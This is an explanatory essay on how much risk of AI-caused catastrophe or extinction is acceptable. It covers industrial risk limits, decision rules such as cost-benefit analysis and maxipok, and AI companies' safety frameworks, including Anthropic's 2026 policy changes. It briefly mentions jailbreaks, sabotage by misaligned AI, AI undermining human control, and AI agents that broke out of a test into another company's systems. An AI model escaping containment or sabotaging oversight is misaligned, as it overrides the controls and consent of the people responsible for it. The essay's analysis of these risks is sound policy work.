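HSE fixed one point on such a line when it said that an accident killing 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. The simplest way to extend the line is to keep the number of deaths multiplied by the yearly frequency at 50 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01. The limit would then be once in 50,000 years for an accident that killed 500 people, and once in 500 million years for one that killed five million. For eight billion deaths, it would be 0.01 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or about one in a trillion a year.

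No known method could show that a developer met this limit. A safety record would need to run for about 2.4 trillion years without a catastrophe, more than 170 times the age of the universe. A calculation would not be reliable enough either. If a serious mistake in it would mean a risk of 1% a year, the chance of such a mistake would have to be below about 1 in 8 billion. The limit would also be thousands of times lower than the existing risk of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet, which Ord puts at about one in a million per century.

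HSE says its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. The criterion came from a study of the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major-hazard sites, its policy is not to force companies to reduce risks that are purely societal, meaning risks that matter only because one accident could kill many people.

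The acceptable level of risk also depends heavily on which existing limit is used as the starting point. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits on the annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Risk is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, and above 1 in a billion under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. If both limits were extended to eight billion deaths, the Swiss one would be 100,000 times stricter.

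The limits for individuals are a more useful comparison because they apply without extrapolation. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's yearly risk of dying in it equals its yearly probability. HSE considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable for members of the public. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% for near-extinction from AI by 2100 works out at about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' 3% at about 1 in 2,600. The first figure would be tolerable if developers had reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable, and the second would be unacceptable. Even 1 in 10,000 is surely too lenient for extinction, since a limit for individuals takes no account of everyone dying together. HSE recognises that some consequences are too extreme for society to accept, however unlikely they are.

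### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

All these limits are risk thresholds, which cap the probability of harm of a given severity. Most AI companies that have set limits instead use capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help. Jackson and colleagues found that nobody has published an authoritative, universally accepted set of either kind of threshold for AI.

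Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle because harm is what society cares about. A company can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for bioweapons and cyberattacks. With capability thresholds alone, it might accept far more danger from one than from the other without noticing. A risk threshold also commits the company before it has a finished model it would like to sell.

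A company can test what a model can do much more reliably than it can estimate how many deaths the model might cause. Koessler and colleagues advise companies to set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. To reduce the temptation to produce low risk estimates, they also suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, so that no one assessor controls the result.

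Suppose a regulator says no model may raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by more than 1 in 10,000. Analysts estimate that 20 groups a year would try, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. A model that can explain textbook methods might raise each group's chance to four in a million, adding 20 × 3 in a million, or 0.6 in 10,000, to the yearly risk. A model that can also correct a group's laboratory mistakes might raise it to 10 in a million, adding 1.8 in 10,000. The capability threshold should therefore be the ability to correct laboratory mistakes. A developer whose model can do this would need safeguards that remove at least about 45% of the added risk.

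In this invented example, the developer can test for a specific ability instead of recalculating the risk for every release. But the capability threshold is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. If 100 groups would try rather than 20, even the weaker model would exceed the limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore say that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until estimates improve.

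Someone also has to define the period and area that the limit covers. A 12-month limit would suit a company's planning cycle but miss a bioweapon that takes three years to build. US nuclear regulators count deaths within one mile of a plant for their individual limit and within 50 miles for their societal one. An AI developer has customers around the world, so its limit may have to cover harm anywhere.

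### A baseline that moves

For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit marginal risk, the risk a model adds. This is reasonable because a developer isn't responsible for all cyberattacks. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one would deprive its users of the benefits and protect hardly anyone. The limit should be an absolute amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

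It is difficult to decide what to compare a new model with when measuring how much risk it adds. Suppose the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack is 1%, and developers agree not to release any model that adds more than 0.1 percentage points compared with the best model already available. Five developers each release two models a year, and every model adds exactly 0.1 points. The chance rises to 2% after one year and 4% after three, even though every developer has kept to the agreement. If they had measured against the original 1%, the second release would have broken the limit.

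A moving baseline can also make two dangerous models look harmless. Once one developer has released a model that helps people build bioweapons, a rival's equally capable model seems to add almost no risk. Withdrawing either model would seem pointless while the other remained available. Koessler and colleagues warn of a worse version, in which developers include in the baseline models they expect their competitors to release. Each developer might then behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

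A fixed baseline would reveal the rise, but it would make the developer that released the second model responsible for the risk added by the first. It would also become outdated as defences improved or criminals found other tools. A limit on marginal risk needs a limit on total risk as well, because the total is what matters in the end.

### Adding up the developers

If one of the five developers in the earlier example, each with an independent 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, eliminates its own risk entirely, the total yearly risk falls from 4.9% to 3.9%. That is a reduction of only about a fifth, even though no limit on that developer's own risk could require it to do more.

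An AI company might do more good by helping its rivals. If five companies each run a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 4.9%. If one of them found a safety method that cut risk by a quarter and shared it with the other four, the total would fall to 3.7%. The least careful company can also add more risk than all the others combined. If four companies each run a 0.1% risk and the fifth runs 5%, the total is 5.4%, and the careful four could lower it by less than half a percentage point by improving their own safety further.

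The risks may not be independent, since developers use similar methods and might share the same flaw. If one flaw would cause all five developers to fail in the same year, the total risk could be as low as 1%. The total cannot exceed 5% however the risks are related, so assuming independence gives an answer close to the worst case in this example.

A regulator could instead set a limit on the total risk and divide it among developers. If society accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year from all frontier AI, each of five developers could have a share of 1 in 50,000. If a sixth developer entered, each share would shrink to 1 in 60,000, and the original five would have to reduce their risk even if their own work had not changed.

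Other industries already divide limits in this way. Aircraft designers split one accident target among about 100 types of failure, and nuclear operators often give each facility on a site a quota. US rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, which regulators later replaced with a single limit of 100 in a million. But in these cases, one company is usually in charge of everything that shares the limit. AI developers are competitors, some in different countries, and none can make another stay within its share.

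### Who should choose the limit

The case for letting companies set their own risk limits is that they know their models best and can act before any law passes. Koessler and colleagues urge them to start experimenting with risk thresholds now. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. But a company that sets its own limit is deciding how much danger other people will face, and it profits from a looser limit.

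Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. They found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the other four industries, while AI companies mainly govern themselves. A regulator can hold every developer in its country to the same limit, and it may have intelligence about terrorists and criminals that companies lack. But it depends on developers for much of what it knows about their models.

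Regulators can also be too strict, and they are not elected. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) blamed an "overly conservative, process-driven culture" for disproportionate decisions, and recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define what risk the nation will tolerate. Ministers then told Parliament that an independent expert panel would review the framework. Reed Smith expected the panel to report by June 2026, but in late July ONR (2026) was still waiting for its findings.

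Letting elected politicians decide would be a smaller change than it sounds, since ministers made the original judgement about Canvey Island. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* likewise describes Parliament as defining the public's attitude to major industrial hazards, with advice from experts and the people affected. The argument for elected politicians is stronger for a risk of extinction, because the choice is mainly about values and the whole population bears the result.

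Public panels would give those people a more direct say. HSE first published its thinking on nuclear risk after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Some experts argued that numerical risks were too hard for most people to grasp and that discussing them would only provoke objections. HSE disagreed, arguing that many people were already worried and ought to have an accurate account. The public may also care about things the numbers leave out. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, a consultation supported licensing adventure centres, even though the historical risk of death was low.

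A panel could still give an unreliable number, because the public's estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on how the question is worded. People might do better after several days studying the evidence. A panel could also answer questions that don't require tiny probabilities, such as whether AI should ever be allowed to pose a greater risk of extinction than asteroids do. It would be less suited to deciding what a model must score on a laboratory test.

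International bodies have the best claim to set the total acceptable risk, because an AI catastrophe could cross borders and a national limit doesn't bind developers elsewhere. A country that eliminated the risk from its own single developer would still face the 3.9% from the other four. Nuclear power is only a partial precedent. It has had an international agency since 1957, but Behrens and Özcan note that many of the International Atomic Energy Agency's standards are not legally binding, and that it leaves specific risk thresholds to national authorities. That works tolerably well when most of the harm from an accident falls on the country that chose the threshold, but a country that chose a lenient limit for AI could expose everyone else to the risk.

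## Which decision rule fits when extinction is possible?

A risk limit is not much help when every option exceeds it or when the safest option is very expensive. A government or board then needs a rule for weighing the danger against the cost, and the main candidates can lead to opposite decisions.

A hypothetical case shows how the decision rules differ. A government has to decide whether to let a developer deploy a powerful new AI system. If it agrees today, the system has a 2% chance of killing everyone. If it waits a year, safety work will cut that chance to 1%, but the delay will cost $10,000 per person in lost output.

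### Cost-benefit analysis

In cost-benefit analysis, officials put a money value on each option's likely gains and losses and choose the option with the largest net gain. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, then a US federal judge, argued for applying this method to extinction. He valued the loss of humanity at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure. Even at that value, a one-in-10-million yearly chance that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth would have an expected cost of $60 million a year.

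US agencies value lives by studying what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that, at the same rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

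In the invented case, waiting is therefore worth $100,000 per person and costs $10,000, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the $10 million figure comes from risks much smaller than 1%, and few people could pay $100,000. But waiting would still be worth more than it costs if the true value were a fifth as large.

Jones asks a related question: if AI development goes ahead anyway, how much should society spend on making it safer? In the model, people divide their income for about ten years between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The risk that remains after spending x is

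δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending on safety, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. People should keep spending until another dollar spent on safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption.

Jones's baseline assumes a starting risk of 1%, of which spending can remove at most half. Devoting a whole year's gross domestic product (GDP) to safety would remove half of that removable part. The baseline places no value on the lives of future generations. Under these assumptions, Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the average recommended spending was 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or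 spending did little to reduce it.

These amounts look too high, even by the paper's own standard. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. Cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to compare one year's cost with the benefit of ten years' spending. With the full cost included, the best amount to spend in the baseline case would be zero.

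Jones's published chapter still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. That could well be true, but it depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. If spending 1% of one year's GDP removed half of the removable risk, each person would pay $850 for a benefit worth $25,000.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply US agencies' usual cost-benefit tests to a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The programme would cost less than $400 billion, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range,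 the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, about 80% of which would go to Americans already alive.

The programme passes a cost-benefit test even without counting foreigners or future generations. The weak point is the estimate of 0.1 percentage points, which is the authors' judgement. If the true figure were below about 0.06, the programme would fail on these cautious assumptions. They think 0.5 is more realistic, and with a less cautious value of life and discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

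### When the expected loss has no limit

Cost-benefit analysis doesn't work if the expected loss is infinite, as it can be when losses are heavy-tailed. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2008) showed that uncertainty about the size of a catastrophe can cause a similar problem. Under Weitzman's "dismal theorem", people should be willing to give up an unlimited amount of what they have today to guarantee a little more in the future.

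An extra dollar matters more to someone who has almost nothing. On a common assumption, it becomes 100 times as valuable each time consumption falls tenfold. The expected value of that dollar stays finite only if each further tenfold fall eventually becomes more than 100 times less likely than the one before. This happens if losses, measured in tenfold falls, follow a bell curve with a known spread.

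But analysts have to estimate the spread from limited data, and allowing for their uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. In one such distribution, a second tenfold fall is about 1,000 times less likely than the first, the third is 58 times less likely than the second, and the fourth is 18 times less likely than the third. By the eleventh, the factor is below three. The value of the extra dollar still rises 100-fold with each tenfold fall, so the total grows without limit.

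Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that Weitzman was right to stress the choice of probability distribution, but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Extreme outcomes must be likely enough, and the harm from them must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. If there is a worst possible loss, the expected loss is finite.

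Extinction arguably has such a limit. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a finite loss of $80 quadrillion, so reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth $800 trillion. An infinite value would not help the government in the invented case decide, because it would give an infinite benefit both to waiting and to deploying an AI system that might prevent a pandemic. The more durable lesson from Weitzman is that officials should ask which worst outcome an analyst included, and why.

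### Precaution and the worst case

Some people would not weigh extinction against money. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues would use cost-benefit analysis for local harms, including nuclear accidents. But they would forbid any action that could cause ruin, meaning harm that could spread everywhere and never be undone, until its proponents showed with near certainty that it was safe. Under this rule, the government in the invented case could not deploy the system at 2% or at 1%.

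The paper's argument is strongest for risks that people take repeatedly, so it fits a series of increasingly powerful AI systems better than a single deployment. But to apply the rule, someone has to decide which suspicions are serious. The paper's main example of a ruinous technology is genetically modified crops, which many scientists consider no more dangerous than ordinary ones.

Under maximin, another cautious rule, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers it generally a terrible rule for regulation, because regulators would give up large benefits to avoid remote dangers. He thinks it can make sense when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities, though it is harder to justify if avoiding that outcome is very costly or means losing very large gains.

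Maximin can't settle the choice in the invented case, because the worst outcome is extinction whether the government deploys now or in a year, even though one option is twice as dangerous as the other. The rule would favour never deploying only if a world without the system were safe from extinction, but a pandemic or a nuclear war could still happen, and a less careful developer might deploy first. Sunstein has long objected to strong versions of the precautionary principle on these grounds, because they forbid every option when every option carries some danger.

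Taleb and colleagues could answer that most harms from delay are not ruin, since humanity can recover from a year of lost growth. This is a good reason to treat extinction differently from a recession, but it doesn't help a government choose between two dangers that could each cause extinction.

### Maximising the chance of survival

Bostrom's maxipok rule does allow that comparison. The name is short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom offers it as a rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole. If humanity could last for millions of years, a year's delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would.

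Under maxipok, the government should wait, because the delay cuts the risk from AI by one percentage point and the lost output hardly matters. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimates of the existential risk over a century as about 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war, or roughly 0.03% a year combined. The delay therefore removes about 30 times as much existential risk as it adds, unless it also gives a careless rival time to deploy first.

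The usual objection is that tiny probabilities of vast stakes would then dominate every decision. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Bostrom later turned into a dialogue. A mugger with no weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a huge reward tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a minuscule chance of it is worth more than the wallet.

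Maxipok's reasoning can lead to a similar conclusion. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom valued a cut in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives or more, assuming at least ten quadrillion future lives. A government that accepted this calculation would let 99 million people die for a reduction in risk too small to detect. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, has long warned policymakers against taking Bostrom's claim literally.

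One reply is that many estimates for AI are not tiny. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, even the superforecasters' median for near-extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. Wearing a seat belt is sensible even though only about one American in 8,000 dies on the roads each year.

This answers the objection for AI risk as a whole, but not for every measure against it. One extra safety test might reduce the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If we count only people alive today, that would save eight lives on average, worth $80 million, and a government could compare this with the cost of the test. If we count ten quadrillion future lives, it would save ten million on average, and almost any price would seem worth paying. Shulman and Thornley say this kind of argument "overshoots", because voters would not accept such sacrifices. They expect a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis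 to reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on future lives.

### Counting the people who die waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the same choice but leaves out future generations. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, some people who die during a delay would have lived for centuries without it.

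In the simplest version of the argument, people would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The 1,400-year figure is the life expectancy of someone whose death rate stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

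Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety improves. With a starting risk of 20%, the best delay is about eight months if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, and 2.6 years if it halves the risk each year. With a starting risk of 1%, it is best to launch immediately unless safety progress is extraordinarily fast. Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful after developers have a system capable enough to study but before they deploy it widely, so he favours reaching that stage quickly and deploying slowly.

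In the invented case, deploying now gives a life expectancy of 0.98 × 1,400, or 1,372 years. Bostrom's formula gives 1,353 years for waiting, so by this measure the government should deploy immediately. Even if the year of safety work removed the risk completely, waiting would still give a slightly shorter life expectancy.

That result depends on a simplification. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die each year, so that people have an average of 40 more years to live. The real number is 62 million a year (170,000 a day), or about 0.8%, because most people alive today are not yet old. The simplification matters less over decades, but it greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. With the real death rate, waiting gives about 1,376 years and comes out slightly ahead.

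Counting these deaths also changes the cost-benefit analysis. If the system would eventually prevent nearly every death, a year's delay costs about $78,000 per person in lost lives and $10,000 in lost output, so a benefit of $100,000 only just makes waiting worthwhile. Slides by Jones (2025) show a similar effect in a different model, in which AI greatly speeds up growth. Fairly risk-averse people would accept an extinction risk of at most 2% in return for higher incomes, but about 25% if AI also halved death rates.

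The surgery analogy leaves out consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of a failed launch of superintelligence. Häggström thinks developers should get the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before launching, and doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many people also care whether humanity continues after them. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people, but that this view may be one part of a better one.

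The paper makes a strong case that the effects of a pause depend on how governments carry it out. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Computing power might also build up during the pause, making progress more sudden afterwards.

The choice of rule matters even more if the government can keep waiting. Suppose every further year halves the risk again and costs the same:

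| Rule | Wait another year if it cuts the risk by more than | Total wait |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of people alive now, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.4 percentage points | None |
| Life expectancy of people alive now, with the real death rate | 0.7 percentage points | 1 year |
| Cost-benefit analysis, ignoring the lives AI would save | 0.1 percentage points | 4 years |
| Maxipok | 0.03 percentage points | 5 or 6 years |

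Taleb and colleagues would wait until the developer could show that the system was almost certainly safe, however long that took. All the rows use the same estimates of AI risk, so better forecasts would not resolve the disagreement.

### Choosing without a forecast

A real government would not know that the risk was 2% or that a year's work would halve it. This is deep uncertainty, in which people don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities or even the possible outcomes. Robust decision making is a method for such cases. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Water agencies have since used it to plan for droughts whose likelihood they can't predict.

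The participants first agree on their goals, the options and what they are unsure about. Analysts then use a computer model to test every option in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without saying how likely each future is. For each future, they calculate every option's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best option in that future. They look for the conditions in which a promising option fails, redesign it and test it again.

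Five futures are enough to show how this works. The table gives the expected loss per person, valuing a life at $10 million and a year's delay at $10,000:

| Future | Deploy now | Wait a year | Wait, but deploy early if a rival is about to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is 0.02%, and a year halves it | $2,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Risk is 2%, and a year halves it | $200,000 | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| Risk is 2%, and a year changes nothing | $200,000 | $210,000 | $210,000 |
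| Risk is 20%, and a year halves it | $2,000,000 | $1,010,000 | $1,010,000 |
| Risk is 2%, but a careless rival deploys after six months at 4% unless the government goes first | $200,000 | $405,000 | $155,000 |

The largest regret from deploying now is $990,000, which occurs if the risk is 20%. Waiting does well unless the rival appears, in which case its regret is $250,000. To address this weakness, the third option has the government wait, but deploy at six months, when the risk is down to 1.5%, if a rival is about to go first. The largest regret from this option is $10,000.

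The third option has a flaw that the table doesn't show. If two governments both adopt it, each may take the other's preparations as the signal to deploy, and then neither gets its year of safety work. Analysts would have to add that future to the table and look for a better option, such as an agreement that both governments wait.

The participants consider probabilities only at the end, when they ask how likely a future would have to be to change their choice. If the risk is either 0.02% or 2%, deploying now is better on average only for someone who is at least 91% sure of the lower figure. People who disagree about the exact risk might still agree that they are less than 91% sure.

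The participants still have to decide which futures to include. If they left out the one with a 20% risk, the largest regret from deploying now would fall from $990,000 to $90,000, and deploying now would look safer than simply waiting a year.

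## How far do AI companies' own safety frameworks go?

Developers, rather than governments, make most of the decisions about when to release a frontier model. Developers make these decisions under frontier safety frameworks, which are their own published policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from their models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies had published one by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI.

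### From threshold to decision

A framework consists mainly of promises that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will have certain safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic's handling of biological weapons risk is a good example because the company has been through every step.

An AI company's safety framework starts with a capability threshold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe.

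Anthropic's tests of its models have been less conclusive than it hoped. In a post explaining its policy, Anthropic (2026) says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that a model would be much help in a real laboratory. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models come out before such studies finish.

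Anthropic decided to act as if a model had crossed the threshold, and in May 2025 it turned on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. The plans it published in 2024, recorded in a log of the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026), describe four layers of protection, an approach known as defence in depth. The company checks who gets special access, screens requests and answers in real time, reviews conversations more slowly afterwards, and hunts for jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round the other layers. Separate security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards.

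At Anthropic, staff experts write the risk assessment and colleagues criticise it, but the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether to go ahead.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it could open new routes to such harm. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

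The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The company also sets lower alert thresholds, so that its tests should give a warning before a model reaches a critical level.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and (tentatively) AI that undermines human control |
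| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse them | Internal governance bodies |
| What holds back a release | A judgement that the risks outweigh the benefits | Inadequate safeguards for a High or Critical model | An inadequate safety case for a level the model has reached |
| If rivals are less careful | Company plans stand, but stricter industry-wide measures don't bind it | May relax its requirements, under conditions | May make its own adoption depend on theirs |

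All three companies make the decision internally and allow themselves to do less if their rivals do less.

For present models, the frameworks differ most on cyberattacks. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The framework worked as intended, though OpenAI later released the model. The same finding about a Claude model would not have crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic had kept cyber operations under "active assessment" in older versions of its policy, but dropped them without explanation in February 2026, along with nuclear and radiological weapons. Williams and Freund guess that the company now thinks these are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Leaving out cyberattacks looks like a mistake after a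 summer in which AI agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment applied whatever Anthropic's rivals did, and people took it to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

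Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, dropped that wording. Anthropic has since made four sets of smaller changes, and version 3.4, in force from July 8, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2. For each threshold, the new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do itself in one column and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. The company says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

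The two columns differ most for automated research, meaning AI that does or greatly speeds up the work of top research teams. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious security projects, record all its critical development work and have AI search the records for threats, assess its models' behaviour systematically, get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them, and publish reviewed reports on all this. Under the industry column, a developer should make a strong argument that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that nobody could use it to cause one, not even thieves backed by a powerful state or the company's own chief executive. A company could complete every activity in Anthropic's plan and still be far from able to make this argument.

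Anthropic's old policy presented protecting model weights against state-level attackers as something the company would do regardless of what other developers did. The new policy recommends this protection for the industry as a whole, at roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the RAND Corporation. Anthropic itself now commits only to the ASL-3 protections it already has.

#### The reasons

Anthropic gives three reasons. First, its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it expected, so crossing one did not produce the clear public evidence that might have persuaded governments and rivals to act. Second, US politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Third, the safeguards for later thresholds might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND describes its highest level, Security Level 5, as not currently possible, and expects a company would need help from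 national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic says it could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined their purpose.

Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that a company has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so triggers a very expensive duty.

The main argument, though, is about collective action. Total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research on the best models. In the earlier example of five equally risky developers, one that stops cuts the total risk by about a fifth. If it continues, its safety research has to cut everyone's risk, its own included, by at least that much to achieve the same reduction.

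That could happen, since rivals do copy safety methods. But the condition is hard to meet, and the calculation ignores the risk that one more strong competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. Nobody has measured either effect. A pause might also do good as a signal. Williams and Freund think that, unlike a worrying paragraph in a report, it would have been credible evidence that Anthropic took the risks seriously and might have pushed others to act.

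#### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it no longer thought it had a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic would delay until it matched them.

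The company says it is worried about a situation between these, a close race in which some rivals are careless. It does not promise to delay in that situation, though it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. It does promise a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works much better than its own and costs no more, but that effort may not involve any delay.

#### Retreat or honesty?

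Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but later viewed it more favourably. They point out that the old promise had an escape clause. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the 2024 version widened this to cover any case in which a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the clause, which would have tempted it to argue that each model added little risk. They prefer that it dropped the promise and said why. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

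They still worry that other companies may copy Anthropic's retreat without copying the new reports that came with it. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals and assesses its own progress. They think it could easily have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. And if the problem is collective action, they argue, the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

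Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying that the policy, unlike vaguer promises, was an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to.

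In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy. He adds that the company had said in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

Karnofsky is right about the text, though the critics seem right about how people understood it. The episode also illustrates a weakness of voluntary limits in general. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board. If a company's own board can rewrite a limit when it becomes expensive, that limit protects outsiders only to the extent that the company wants to avoid embarrassment.

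### The Risk Reports

In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover its public models and its riskier internal ones, estimate the risk that remains from each danger, and explain why the benefits to the world justify it. If Anthropic decides that the industry's total risk is high, and defends going ahead partly by arguing that rivals would pose the risk anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This check is sensible because any developer could use that argument to excuse almost any risk.

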